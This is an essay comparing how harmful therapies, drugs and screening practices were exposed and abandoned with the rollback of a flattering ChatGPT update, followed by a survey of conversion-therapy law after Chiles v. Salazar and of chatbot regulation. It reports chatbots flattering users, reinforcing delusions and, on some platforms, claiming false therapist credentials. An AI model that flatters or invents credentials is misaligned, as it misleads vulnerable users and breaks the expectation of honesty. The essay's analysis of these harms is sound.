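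Paying customers have pushed chatbots towards both flattery and honesty. A business that pays for computer code loses money if the chatbot praises a faulty program, so it has good reason to prefer an honest chatbot. This market is large. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) puts the reported annualised revenue of Anthropic, whose coding tool is popular with developers, at more than $65 billion, and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses.

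But paying customers also got GPT-4o back. A company can sell the same model with a businesslike manner to customers who want accurate code and a friendly manner to those who want a companion. The demand for accurate code therefore gives little protection to people who want a companion.

Competition for ordinary users remained intense. In October 2025, the month OpenAI announced its mental health improvements, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman followed with a "code red" in December. His memo mentioned user signals like those that had made GPT-4o popular.

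### Who measured the improvement

Despite these pressures, later models seem to handle people in crisis better. In October 2025 psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition rather than just a generic recommendation to call a crisis line. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier trial also found a marked improvement in simulated mental health crises.

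Other evidence comes from people with no obvious reason to favour OpenAI. In both Transluce's simulations and DelusionEval's replayed conversations, newer models reinforced delusions much less often than GPT-4o. The methods differ enough that a shared flaw is unlikely to explain all of these results. OpenAI's own estimate for GPT-5 also suggests an improvement and is the only one based on ordinary use of ChatGPT, but outsiders can't check it.

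The improvement was greatest in replies to people with obvious symptoms, where testers had been looking. Vasan found that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, and the MIT lab found that it responded less well when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses concern people who keep coming back, and their return would count as a success in an A/B test that rewards daily use.

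## Timescales compared: from first use to warning, proof, rejection and decline

OpenAI withdrew its most flattering update within five days, whereas harmful therapies lasted for decades and most never disappeared completely. The table gives the dates of first use, warning, proof, rejection and decline for each practice and for the update, with a question mark where a date is missing.

| Practice | First use | First published warning | First controlled evidence of harm | Official rejection | Measurable fall in use |
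|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debriefing | 1983 | ? | 1997 (disputed) | 2005 (Britain) | ? |
| Scared Straight | Early 1970s | ? | 1982 | ? | ? |
| Facilitated communication | 1970s | ? | 1989 | 1994 (partial) | ? |
| Recovered-memory therapy | 1980s | ? | 1995 (indirect) | 1990s | About 2000 (partial) |
| Attachment therapy | 1960s–70s | ? | None | 2001 (rebirthing), 2006 (wider methods) | ? |
| Cambridge-Somerville programme | About 1940 | ? | Late 1970s | None needed | About 1945, when it ended |
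| ChatGPT update | 24 April 2025 | Within days | None | 28 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 |

Some of these dates make psychotherapy look faster than it was. The 1995 experiment showed that suggestion can create a false memory, not that therapy had harmed anyone. The American Psychological Association's 1994 resolution called facilitated communication unproved but didn't ask therapists to stop using it. Early warnings are hard to date because they are often private complaints. For example, the attachment therapist Robert Zaslow surrendered his licence in 1971, but only people who heard about it were warned.

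Recovered-memory therapy is the only practice here for which data even roughly show how use changed over time, and those data come from clients' recollections of what their therapists said about repressed abuse.

The next table gives the intervals. Its last column gives the time from the first controlled evidence to the year of the latest known use of the practice.

| Practice | First use to evidence | Evidence to official rejection | Evidence to latest known use |
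|---|---|---|---|
| Debriefing | 14 years | 8 years | At least 26 years |
| Scared Straight | About 10 years | ? | At least 29 years |
| Facilitated communication | 10–19 years | 5 years | At least 25 years |
| Recovered-memory therapy | 6–15 years | Around the same time | At least 22 years |
| Cambridge-Somerville programme | Over 35 years | – | Ended 30 years before the evidence |

The harm from the Cambridge-Somerville programme took the longest to expose. The other four practices in this table each lasted longer after the first controlled evidence than before it. But the last column shows only how long a practice survived, so it can miss a steep decline. The 2011 television series about Scared Straight, for example, would have been possible even if nine-tenths of the prisons had dropped the programme by then.

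### A quick test that nobody ran

It would make sense if proof came fastest where a blinded test was possible, and slowest where only a long follow-up could show the harm. To check this, it helps to split the delay in two:

time to proof = time before anyone starts a proper test + time the test takes

The second part, the time the study itself takes, follows the expected order. The picture test of facilitated communication takes an afternoon. Finckenauer followed teenagers for six months after their prison visits, Bisson followed burns patients for 13 months, and McCord traced the Cambridge-Somerville men after about thirty years.

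The total doesn't follow that order, because the first part was often much longer. Facilitated communication went at least ten years without a controlled test, so its harm took about as long to expose as that of debriefing. Debriefing was ten years old when Bisson's trial began, and the results took about four more. The Cambridge-Somerville researchers assigned boys at random from the start, so there the delay was all follow-up. (Thirty years may be more than they needed. The 1951 evaluation found little difference, but nobody knows what a check in 1960 would have found.)

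The test was quick, which made the result easy to repeat. Researchers had published dozens of studies of facilitated communication by late 1993, only three years after Biklen's article. By then parents were facing criminal charges, so courts and families urgently needed to find out who was typing. Six practices are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the delay depends at least as much on when people have reason to doubt a practice as on how hard the practice is to test.

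### How long dangerous drugs stay on sale

Drugs are a useful comparison because regulators license them, collect reports of side effects and can take them off the market. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, traced drugs that at least one country had withdrawn, nearly all of them between 1953 and 2013. The table gives median intervals. (Medians don't add up, which is why 8 and 6 don't make 18.)

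| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the side effect | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

A first report of a drug's side effect is roughly equivalent to a first warning about a therapy. Attachment therapy took 30 years to get from Zaslow's loss of his licence to Colorado's ban on rebirthing, and 35 to the task force's wider rejection. A quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more to get from first report to withdrawal, so 30 years would be long even for a slow withdrawal.

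Regulators were quicker partly because they didn't wait for proof. Case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals, and randomised trials or systematic reviews for only about 7%. Some of the drugs may therefore have been harmless. The withdrawals were also inconsistent across countries, since only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

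Reported deaths didn't always lead to quick withdrawal. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs that authorities or manufacturers had withdrawn because of deaths. Of those launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years. The average delay was four years when people had died at normal doses and 13 years when they had died of overdoses. A manufacturer can blame an overdose on the patient, much as attachment therapists blamed deaths at home on parents misusing the method.

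Less obvious harms may also take longer to notice. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the first report of heart damage came a median of 5.5 years after launch, and the first report of drug abuse after 15 years. But the drugs that damaged hearts mostly worked differently from those that people abused, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

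### Officially rejected and still in use

Doctors can continue a practice after being advised against it, but they can't keep prescribing a drug that has been withdrawn. LeLaurin, Pluta and colleagues (2025), in *Time to de-implementation of low-value cancer screening practices*, studied six kinds of cancer screening that an official American task force advises against, and measured how long use took to halve after the key evidence appeared.

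Cervical screening of women under 21 took four years to halve, and fell by more than half within about a year of the official advice. Screening of women over 65 took 16 years to halve, 13 of them after the advice. Prostate blood tests for men of 70 and over still hadn't halved more than 11 years after the task force rejected them. In one large group of insured men aged 70 to 74, the share tested fell from 37% in 2011, the year before the rejection, to 33% in 2015, then rose to 50% in 2019.

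For the other four kinds of screening, LeLaurin and colleagues couldn't find adequate national figures from before and after the advice. Clinics keep records of screening and bill insurers for it, so it should be far easier to count than sessions in which adults hold a child down.

Use can also fall and then recover. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) describes a 2007 trial in which stents, small tubes that hold heart arteries open, worked no better than drugs as a first treatment for stable chest pain. American doctors did 13% fewer stenting procedures the following month, but by 2010 the number had returned to its earlier level.

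Most of the evidence on medical practices is more encouraging. Niven, Mrklas and colleagues (2015), in *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, found 39 studies of how use of a practice changed after evidence emerged against it, and use fell in 36 of them. It fell in all 13 studies where someone had actively intervened, for example by retraining doctors or taking a drug off the market. However, seven of those 13 covered the withdrawal of one painkiller, rofecoxib, and reducing a practice's use is much easier than ending it.

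Medical practices were also in use for a similar time before contrary evidence appeared. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) identified 64 cancer practices that trials had found to be no better than an earlier or simpler standard of care. Doctors had been using them for a median of at least nine years, and in one case for 50. Debriefing's 14 years of use before its first negative trial are therefore not exceptional.

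Belief in a claim can also persist after strong evidence against it appears. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined articles that cited two well-known 1993 studies suggesting that vitamin E prevents heart disease. A large trial contradicted the claim in 2000, but 50% of citing articles still favoured vitamin E in 2005, compared with 77% in 1997 and 57% in 2001. Authors who cite the original studies are probably more sympathetic to them than most doctors, and the articles don't show what doctors prescribed. But the results resemble the surveys in which most therapists continued to believe in repression after the lawsuits.

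Debriefing shows how hard it can be to tell whether a therapy has declined. In 2020, 15 years after British guidance advised against it, some medical articles recommended it for health workers treating Covid patients. *The myth of psychological debriefings during the corona pandemic* (Van Overmeire, 2020) pointed out that one of these articles cited two reviews in support, although both had found too little evidence to recommend debriefing.

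In the winter of 2023–24, 18 of Ireland's 19 maternity units reported what they offered staff after events such as the death of a baby (Hennessy and O'Donoghue, 2026, *Psychosocial supports for staff in maternity hospitals and units following adverse events*). Nine said they offered critical incident debriefing, and Irish national standards ask hospital managers to recognise the importance of debriefing staff. But respondents confused different kinds of debriefing, so some of the nine may have meant an ordinary meeting about what went wrong. One survey also can't show whether use is rising or falling.

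Name changes make it even harder to count debriefings. British guidance tells midwives to have a conversation with new mothers about the birth rather than offer them a debrief. *Policy, service, and training provision for women following a traumatic birth* found that services for these women went by names such as debriefing, counselling and reflective listening. The British armed forces now use a peer-support scheme that, according to Stileman and Jones, shares many of debriefing's aims and practices. If these services had kept the old method under a new name, a count of "debriefings" would wrongly show a decline in the practice.

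### Why a chatbot update could disappear in five days

OpenAI could remove its April 2025 update quickly because it controlled every copy. It didn't have to persuade thousands of practitioners one at a time, or wait for each country to act. A company that lets people download a model can't recall the copies.

The fault was also easy to see. Users could post a ridiculous reply within minutes of getting it, without waiting months to find out how it had affected them. OpenAI acted on complaints, without controlled evidence of harm, and drug regulators usually did the same.

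The update's row in the table also dates one version of a product, while the other rows date practices. Flattery as an interaction pattern has lasted years longer than the update. Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so developers knew about the problem more than two years before the update. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged flattery when the update came out, so official rejection came before the most notorious example. Cheng and colleagues reported controlled evidence of flattery's effects in 2025. Flattery persisted in the version that OpenAI restored, and outsiders can't measure how far it has declined in ordinary conversations since then.

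Five days is also a long time for a product with around 500 million weekly users. If 10,000 therapists each tried a bad technique on 50 new clients a year, they would need 20 years to reach 10 million people, or 2% of those users. This compares only reach, since a few flattering replies will usually affect someone less than months of bad therapy.

### The harms that nobody found

The table includes only therapies that somebody eventually found evidence of harm for, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose that 100 harmful practices began 40 years ago, and that each year researchers expose 2.5% of those still undetected. By now they would have exposed about 64, after an average of 17 years. The average for all 100 would be 40 years, but nobody could calculate it because the other 36 would still be undetected.

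The same bias affects the drug figures. A drug launched in 2003 can't have an interval of more than ten years in a study whose last withdrawals were in 2013. Drugs launched after 1960 had shorter intervals, and Onakpoya and colleagues reasonably attribute some of the difference to better monitoring, but this bias must account for part of it.

Researchers may have found some harms without publishing them. Lilienfeld warned that researchers who expect a treatment to help may not publish a trial in which it hurts people, and he supported a public register of all such studies. He also stressed that a treatment missing from his list isn't necessarily safe. For instance, court-ordered treatment for people who abuse their spouses had shown early signs of harm, but no independent team had confirmed them in controlled studies.

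Nobody knows how many harmful practices are missing from the table. Prasad and Ioannidis cite a survey of Cochrane reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of the treatments. Most are probably not harmful, but some could be. The table may also include practices that are not harmful. Debriefing is in it, although the evidence that it harms people is weak, and a similar table made between 2000 and 2007 might well have included grief counselling.

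An undetected harm from a therapy may continue for decades, which gives researchers time to find it. But a chatbot version that made people slightly slower to see a doctor could be replaced after four months, before anyone had compared its users with a control group. The harm would then be missing from any later table, and developers could unknowingly repeat the mistake.

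## Institutions that ended practices, and those that can act on chatbots

Researchers can show that a practice does harm, but they can't make anyone stop using it. In psychotherapy, ending harmful practices was left to a loose collection of institutions, none of which had power over everyone who practised.

| Lever | Whom it binds | Example of its speed | How practitioners got round it |
|---|---|---|---|
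| Professional resolution | Nobody directly, though members may follow it | Facilitated communication: 5 years after the first controlled test | Gave the method a new name |
| Clinical guideline | Clinicians whose employers follow it | Debriefing: 8 years after the first trial that suggested harm | Gave the session a new name |
| Licensing board | Licence holders | Attachment therapy: Zaslow lost his licence in 1971, 29 years before Candace Newmaker died | Worked without a licence |
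| Insurer or public payer | Practitioners who want its money | Conversion therapy: New York restricted insurance cover three years before it banned the practice | Could charge clients directly |
| Statute | Whoever it names | Rebirthing: within a year of a death | Could use techniques outside the definition |
| Lawsuit by a former patient | The defendant, and others through fear | Recovered memories: roughly a decade after the practice spread | Used a milder version |

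The institutions with real power over practitioners had it over only some of them. A board can take away a therapist's licence, but the therapists who killed Candace were unlicensed. A professional association can address a whole field, but a therapist it expels can usually go on seeing clients. The power of payers is harder to judge, because a therapist can bill an hour of almost anything as treatment for depression, and nobody knows how often this happens.

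Training courses have probably preserved more harmful methods than they have ended, since people who teach a method tend to believe in it. Biklen's institute at Syracuse University removed "facilitated communication" from its name in 2010 but continued to teach it. Journalists can't force anyone to abandon a practice, but they can expose it quickly. The American television series *Frontline* broadcast an exposé of facilitated communication in October 1993, ten months before the psychologists' resolution. Publicity can also promote a harmful practice, as television did when it made Scared Straight famous.

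### Conversion therapy

American legislators have passed more laws against conversion therapy than against any other talking treatment. The term covers attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and therapists tried to cure it with psychoanalysis, or with electric shocks while the patient looked at pictures of people of the same sex. Practitioners have largely abandoned the shocks and now mostly use conversation and prayer.

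Professional bodies turned against conversion therapy gradually. In 2009, an American Psychological Association task force reviewed the research on sexual orientation and concluded that attempts to change it were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. The American Counseling Association passed a resolution against the practice in 2017, according to Lesley's *The Invisible Child*, and the main American medical associations have also denounced it.

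The evidence that conversion therapy does harm comes mainly from surveys. In 2020 John Blosnich and colleagues analysed a survey of about 1,500 American adults who were not heterosexual. The 7% who had been through the therapy had nearly twice the odds of having seriously considered suicide, after the researchers adjusted for abuse and other troubles in childhood. The sociologist Paul Sullins reanalysed the data and objected that much of the suicidal thinking had come before the therapy.

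That is a fair objection to the claim that the therapy caused the suicidal thoughts, because families may send a child to a therapist when he is already miserable. It does nothing to show that the therapy works. Becket, a legal group that represents counsellors challenging the bans, claims that "the best available science" is on their side. That goes much too far, since no good trial has shown that talking can change whom someone is attracted to. The case against conversion therapy resembles the case against attachment therapy before the deaths: no proven benefit, and signs of harm that fall short of proof. (Blosnich's survey was about sexual orientation, so it can't settle what talk therapy does for a teenager who is distressed about gender.)

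Nobody can say whether the use of conversion therapy has fallen. Saint Louis University's *Conversion Therapy Laws Dataset Tracks 12 Years of U.S. State Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that 698,000 American adults have had it, about half of them as minors. That estimate counts everyone who has ever had the therapy, including people treated in the 1970s. The Movement Advancement Project (2025), a think tank that tracks laws on gay and transgender people, cites research that found active practitioners in at least 48 states. It adds that they often work in secret or use other names.

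### Twenty-four bans and their gaps

California passed the first state ban on conversion therapy in September 2012. By the end of 2019 there were 20, and by June 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia had bans, according to the Movement Advancement Project's *LGBTQ Youth* (2026). Nearly all protect only minors. They apply to licensed professionals but not to clergy or anyone else without a state licence, so a parent can legally take a child to a pastor for conversion therapy.

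Enforcement of conversion therapy laws depends heavily on licensing boards. Ex-Gay Watch's *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) summarises research by Monideepa Becerra and Glenn Turner, who counted 30 jurisdictions with some law on the practice. In half of them, action against the practitioner's licence was the only penalty. Boards usually wait for complaints, and a teenager whose parents chose the therapist is unlikely to file one. Michigan passed its ban in 2023, and more than two years later its regulators had disciplined nobody under it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan’s Conversion-Therapy Ban to Be Probed by Sixth Circuit*. The ban may have deterred licensed therapists, or they may have continued without anyone complaining.

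### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. Some of her young clients want to reduce unwanted attractions or feel more at ease with their bodies, and she wanted to help them. Colorado's 2019 law forbade this, but explicitly allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support and to help someone undergoing gender transition. A counsellor who broke it risked a fine, probation or the loss of her licence. Chiles sued before the state had taken any action against her, and did not object to the ban on physical techniques.

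Two lower courts ruled for Colorado. They reasoned that the law regulated professional conduct and restricted speech only incidentally, so the state just had to show that the law was a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, eight to one, that they should have applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply that test, which few laws pass, and strongly hinted that Colorado would lose, according to Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*.

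The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) has three main steps. First, Chiles only speaks, and a state can't turn her speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. Second, the law took sides, since she could encourage a client in one direction but not in the other. Third, Colorado could not point to a long tradition of such rules. The first bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976, and licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications, not her opinions. The state compared its law to malpractice suits, but the Court replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty injured him, whereas Colorado could punish Chiles without showing that she had hurt anyone.

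Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the majority and pointed out that a law banning therapists from *affirming* a young person's sexual orientation would raise the same problem. History supports her point, since a state that required therapists to follow the professional consensus in 1960 would have punished those who told gay patients they were not ill.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that the law held Chiles to the same standard of care as every other professional. She warned that treatments consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable", even through malpractice suits (quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*). Her worry about malpractice looks overstated, because the majority explicitly contrasted Colorado's law with such suits, but her worry about licensing is more serious. Bloomberg Government's *Doctors Can’t Be Made to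 Check Their Judgment at Exam Room Door*, a commentary in favour of the ruling, concedes that professionals will probably be free to say "dumb, even dangerous, things".

The ruling also means that American law treats words and medicines very differently. *This is Not Medical Advice* (2026), from the health law centre CHLPI, contrasts the ruling with the Court's decision a year earlier to uphold Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming medical care for minors.

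### What states can still do about harmful talk

States now have to rely more on remedies that apply after harm has occurred, and these work badly for the kind of harm that controlled trials detect. If a talking treatment raised the share of people with a bad outcome from 30% to 41%, as Scared Straight may do, it would be responsible for only 11 of every 41 bad outcomes. That is too few for anyone to win a malpractice suit on the statistics alone.

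A licensing board can forbid such a treatment for everyone because it doesn't need to prove who was injured. It can probably still do so if the rule takes no side in a dispute. A ban on single-session debriefing, for example, would restrict a procedure, whatever the debriefer believes. A rule against telling clients that they have repressed memories of abuse would be harder to defend, because that claim expresses a belief about the mind that many therapists hold. Kagan wrote that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would pose "a different and more difficult question", so nobody yet knows how much the states may restrict.

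Colorado is already testing this with a law that took effect in July 2026. The law forbids professionals from directing a patient toward a "predetermined" sexual orientation or gender identity, or trying to reduce attraction to a particular sex. As written, it also bars therapists from steering a child toward being gay or transgender. But Chiles says her clients set the goals and she begins with none, so the first prohibition may not apply to her, though the second probably does.

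Toomer (2026) reported in *Colorado lawmakers approve new definition of 'conversion therapy' after Supreme Court ruling* that the same law lets former patients sue at any time, where previously they had two years. Removing the limit is sensible, because people can take many years to conclude that therapy harmed them, as did many who withdrew accusations based on recovered memories. Former patients can also sue the organisations that employed the therapist. The governor also barred the state from funding conversion therapy.

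Other states have retreated. Michigan agreed in July 2026 not to enforce its ban, and an attorney quoted in Michigan Public's *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban* (2026) suggested using consumer-fraud law instead. This has worked once, in 2015, when a New Jersey jury found that JONAH, a Jewish organisation that sold conversion therapy, had defrauded its clients by claiming it could cure them of homosexuality. The clients had to show that JONAH had made false claims and cost them money, which is much easier than proving what had caused a depression. JONAH agreed to close, but its leaders carried on under another name, and in 2019 a judge ordered the new organisation to shut down too.

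### Banning the word "therapy"

Chatbots have no licence and belong to no professional association, so several of the older ways of ending harmful practices cannot be used on them. Companies can also rename a product more easily than a therapist can rename a method. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots for Therapy*, an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, points out that companies can avoid rules on treatment by offering "life advice, coaching, and support".

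Illinois passed one of the first laws on AI therapy in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. The law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. According to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned these chatbots by November 2026.

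The Illinois law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. ChatGPT therefore remained available in Illinois, although far more people confide in it than in any therapy app. Slingshot AI withdrew its therapy app from the state. Earkick changed its chatbot's description from "AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

The Illinois law may push people from products that clinicians helped design to products built without them. Therabot, which has supporting trial evidence, apparently could not be offered to the public in Illinois without a licensed professional in charge. Supporters of the law can reply that a company shouldn't sell a product as therapy before anyone has shown that it is safe, and that the word "therapy" leads people to trust the product.

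Regulators have the strongest case when a chatbot presents false credentials because, as in the JONAH case, acting against a false claim doesn't require proof that anyone became ill. The psychiatric editorial describes an investigation in which chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platforms gave false degrees and licence numbers. In June 2025 a coalition of consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, and every state's attorney general to investigate the two companies.

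### Rules for companions

New York and California regulate companion chatbots according to what they do, regardless of what their makers call them. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and discussing personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human.

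California's law, in force since January 2026, has a broader definition. It covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A general-purpose chatbot that people treat as a friend probably qualifies, even if its developer meant it for office work. Operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide and give known minors extra reminders and protections. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

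These laws deal with the most visible dangers. Neither would stop a chatbot from agreeing with a man that his wife is plotting against him, as long as it reminded him every three hours that it was a machine. Reminders may not help much, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies swayed people just as much when they believed an AI had written them.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This will be the first regular public count of its kind, but it will be hard to interpret. A doubling in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress, or that it had started mentioning a crisis line whenever a user seemed sad. The first reports will cover 2026, so a model released that January and retired after 16 months, as some have been, would be withdrawn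 before reporting begins.

### Federal regulators

The FDA's authority over software depends mainly on what the maker intends it to do, so the agency can normally regulate apps sold as treatment but not general-purpose chatbots. In November 2025, when it had authorised no mental health devices built on generative AI, the agency asked its advisers how to assess them.

Makers of authorised devices must report deaths and serious injuries, so approval brings the kind of monitoring that general chatbots lack. The FDA can also approve a plan for specified future changes, so a company doesn't need new permission for every update. Such a plan would suit a structured treatment app, but it would be much harder to write for an app that runs on another developer's general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways the next version will behave differently.

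The FTC can require a company to provide internal information without classifying its product as a treatment. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. The companies must answer, which gives the agency access to some of the internal evidence that settlements keep out of court.

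But the inquiry is a study, not a prosecution, and it focuses on young people. Such studies can also take longer than most chatbot models stay in use. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

### The European Union's wider reach

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models whether or not anyone sells them as treatment. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's reported rate, 3% would be $1.2 billion.

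Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include harm to public health. They must report serious incidents to the Commission, including deaths and serious damage to someone's health.

| Rule or regulator | Reaches a general chatbot not sold as treatment? | Regular reports of harm? | Who sees data from the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Mostly not | No | Nobody routinely |
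| New York companion law | Only if it is designed to simulate a relationship | No | Nobody routinely |
| California companion law | Probably | No, but yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 | The state, which publishes them |
| FDA | Normally not | Yes, for authorised devices | The FDA |
| FTC inquiry | Yes, at seven companies | No, one set of answers | FTC staff |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Serious incidents, for the most capable models | The Commission and its experts |

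The European powers are the strongest of these, but they have weaknesses too. Incident reports are case reports, so they will mostly miss slow or common harms. Before reporting a user's death, a developer also has to learn of it and decide whether its model was involved. The Commission could fill part of this gap by using its power to test models, for example by testing each major version with simulated patients. The Act allows such tests but doesn't require the Commission to run them at every update, and they wouldn't show what happened to real users.

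### Chatbots and free speech

*Chiles* could make some American chatbot laws harder to defend. A state that banned chatbots from endorsing particular beliefs would be regulating what they express, and perhaps favouring one viewpoint. Courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. Early in the Garcia case, the judge declined to treat it as protected speech, and the case settled before a higher court could consider the question.

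Several existing rules look safer. The Illinois law resembles a traditional requirement that therapists have certain qualifications. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human resemble factual disclosures in commercial speech, which the Supreme Court treats more leniently. A duty to test for harm and report the results would also leave a company free to decide what its chatbot says, though companies might object that it compels them to speak.

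### Who should carry the burden

In *Warning*, the psychiatrist Frances (2025) wrote that it was "probably impossible to regulate artificial intelligence" and that no one was really trying. This was out of date almost at once, since Illinois passed its law the same month. He also called therapists' professional associations passive and slow, which is too harsh, because the American Psychological Association had already urged the FTC to act against chatbots that posed as therapists. He was right that companies generally didn't have to report harm, and in the United States this remains largely true of general-purpose chatbots.

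Companies complain about cost and delay. The psychiatric editorial quotes a New York Times article in which developers of therapy apps must choose between "seeking F.D.A. approval and staying relevant", because unregulated competitors release new versions every week. Woebot, a carefully scripted therapy chatbot, has closed. Larger developers object more to following different rules in every state. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation.

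Critics answer that the public now carries the burden. The editorial argues that companies should have to show their products are safe before releasing them to everyone. California's legislators considered a more modest requirement, regular outside audits, but removed it from the companion law before passing it.

A start-up with one app and 20 employees can reasonably complain about cost. The complaint is much weaker from a company with hundreds of millions of users, which could easily afford a month-long trial and an audit with simulated patients for every major release. Current rules in the United States largely put the heavier burden on the companies less able to afford it. A small company that calls its product therapy faces bans or a requirement for medical approval, while a very large company that calls its product an assistant mostly faces neither.
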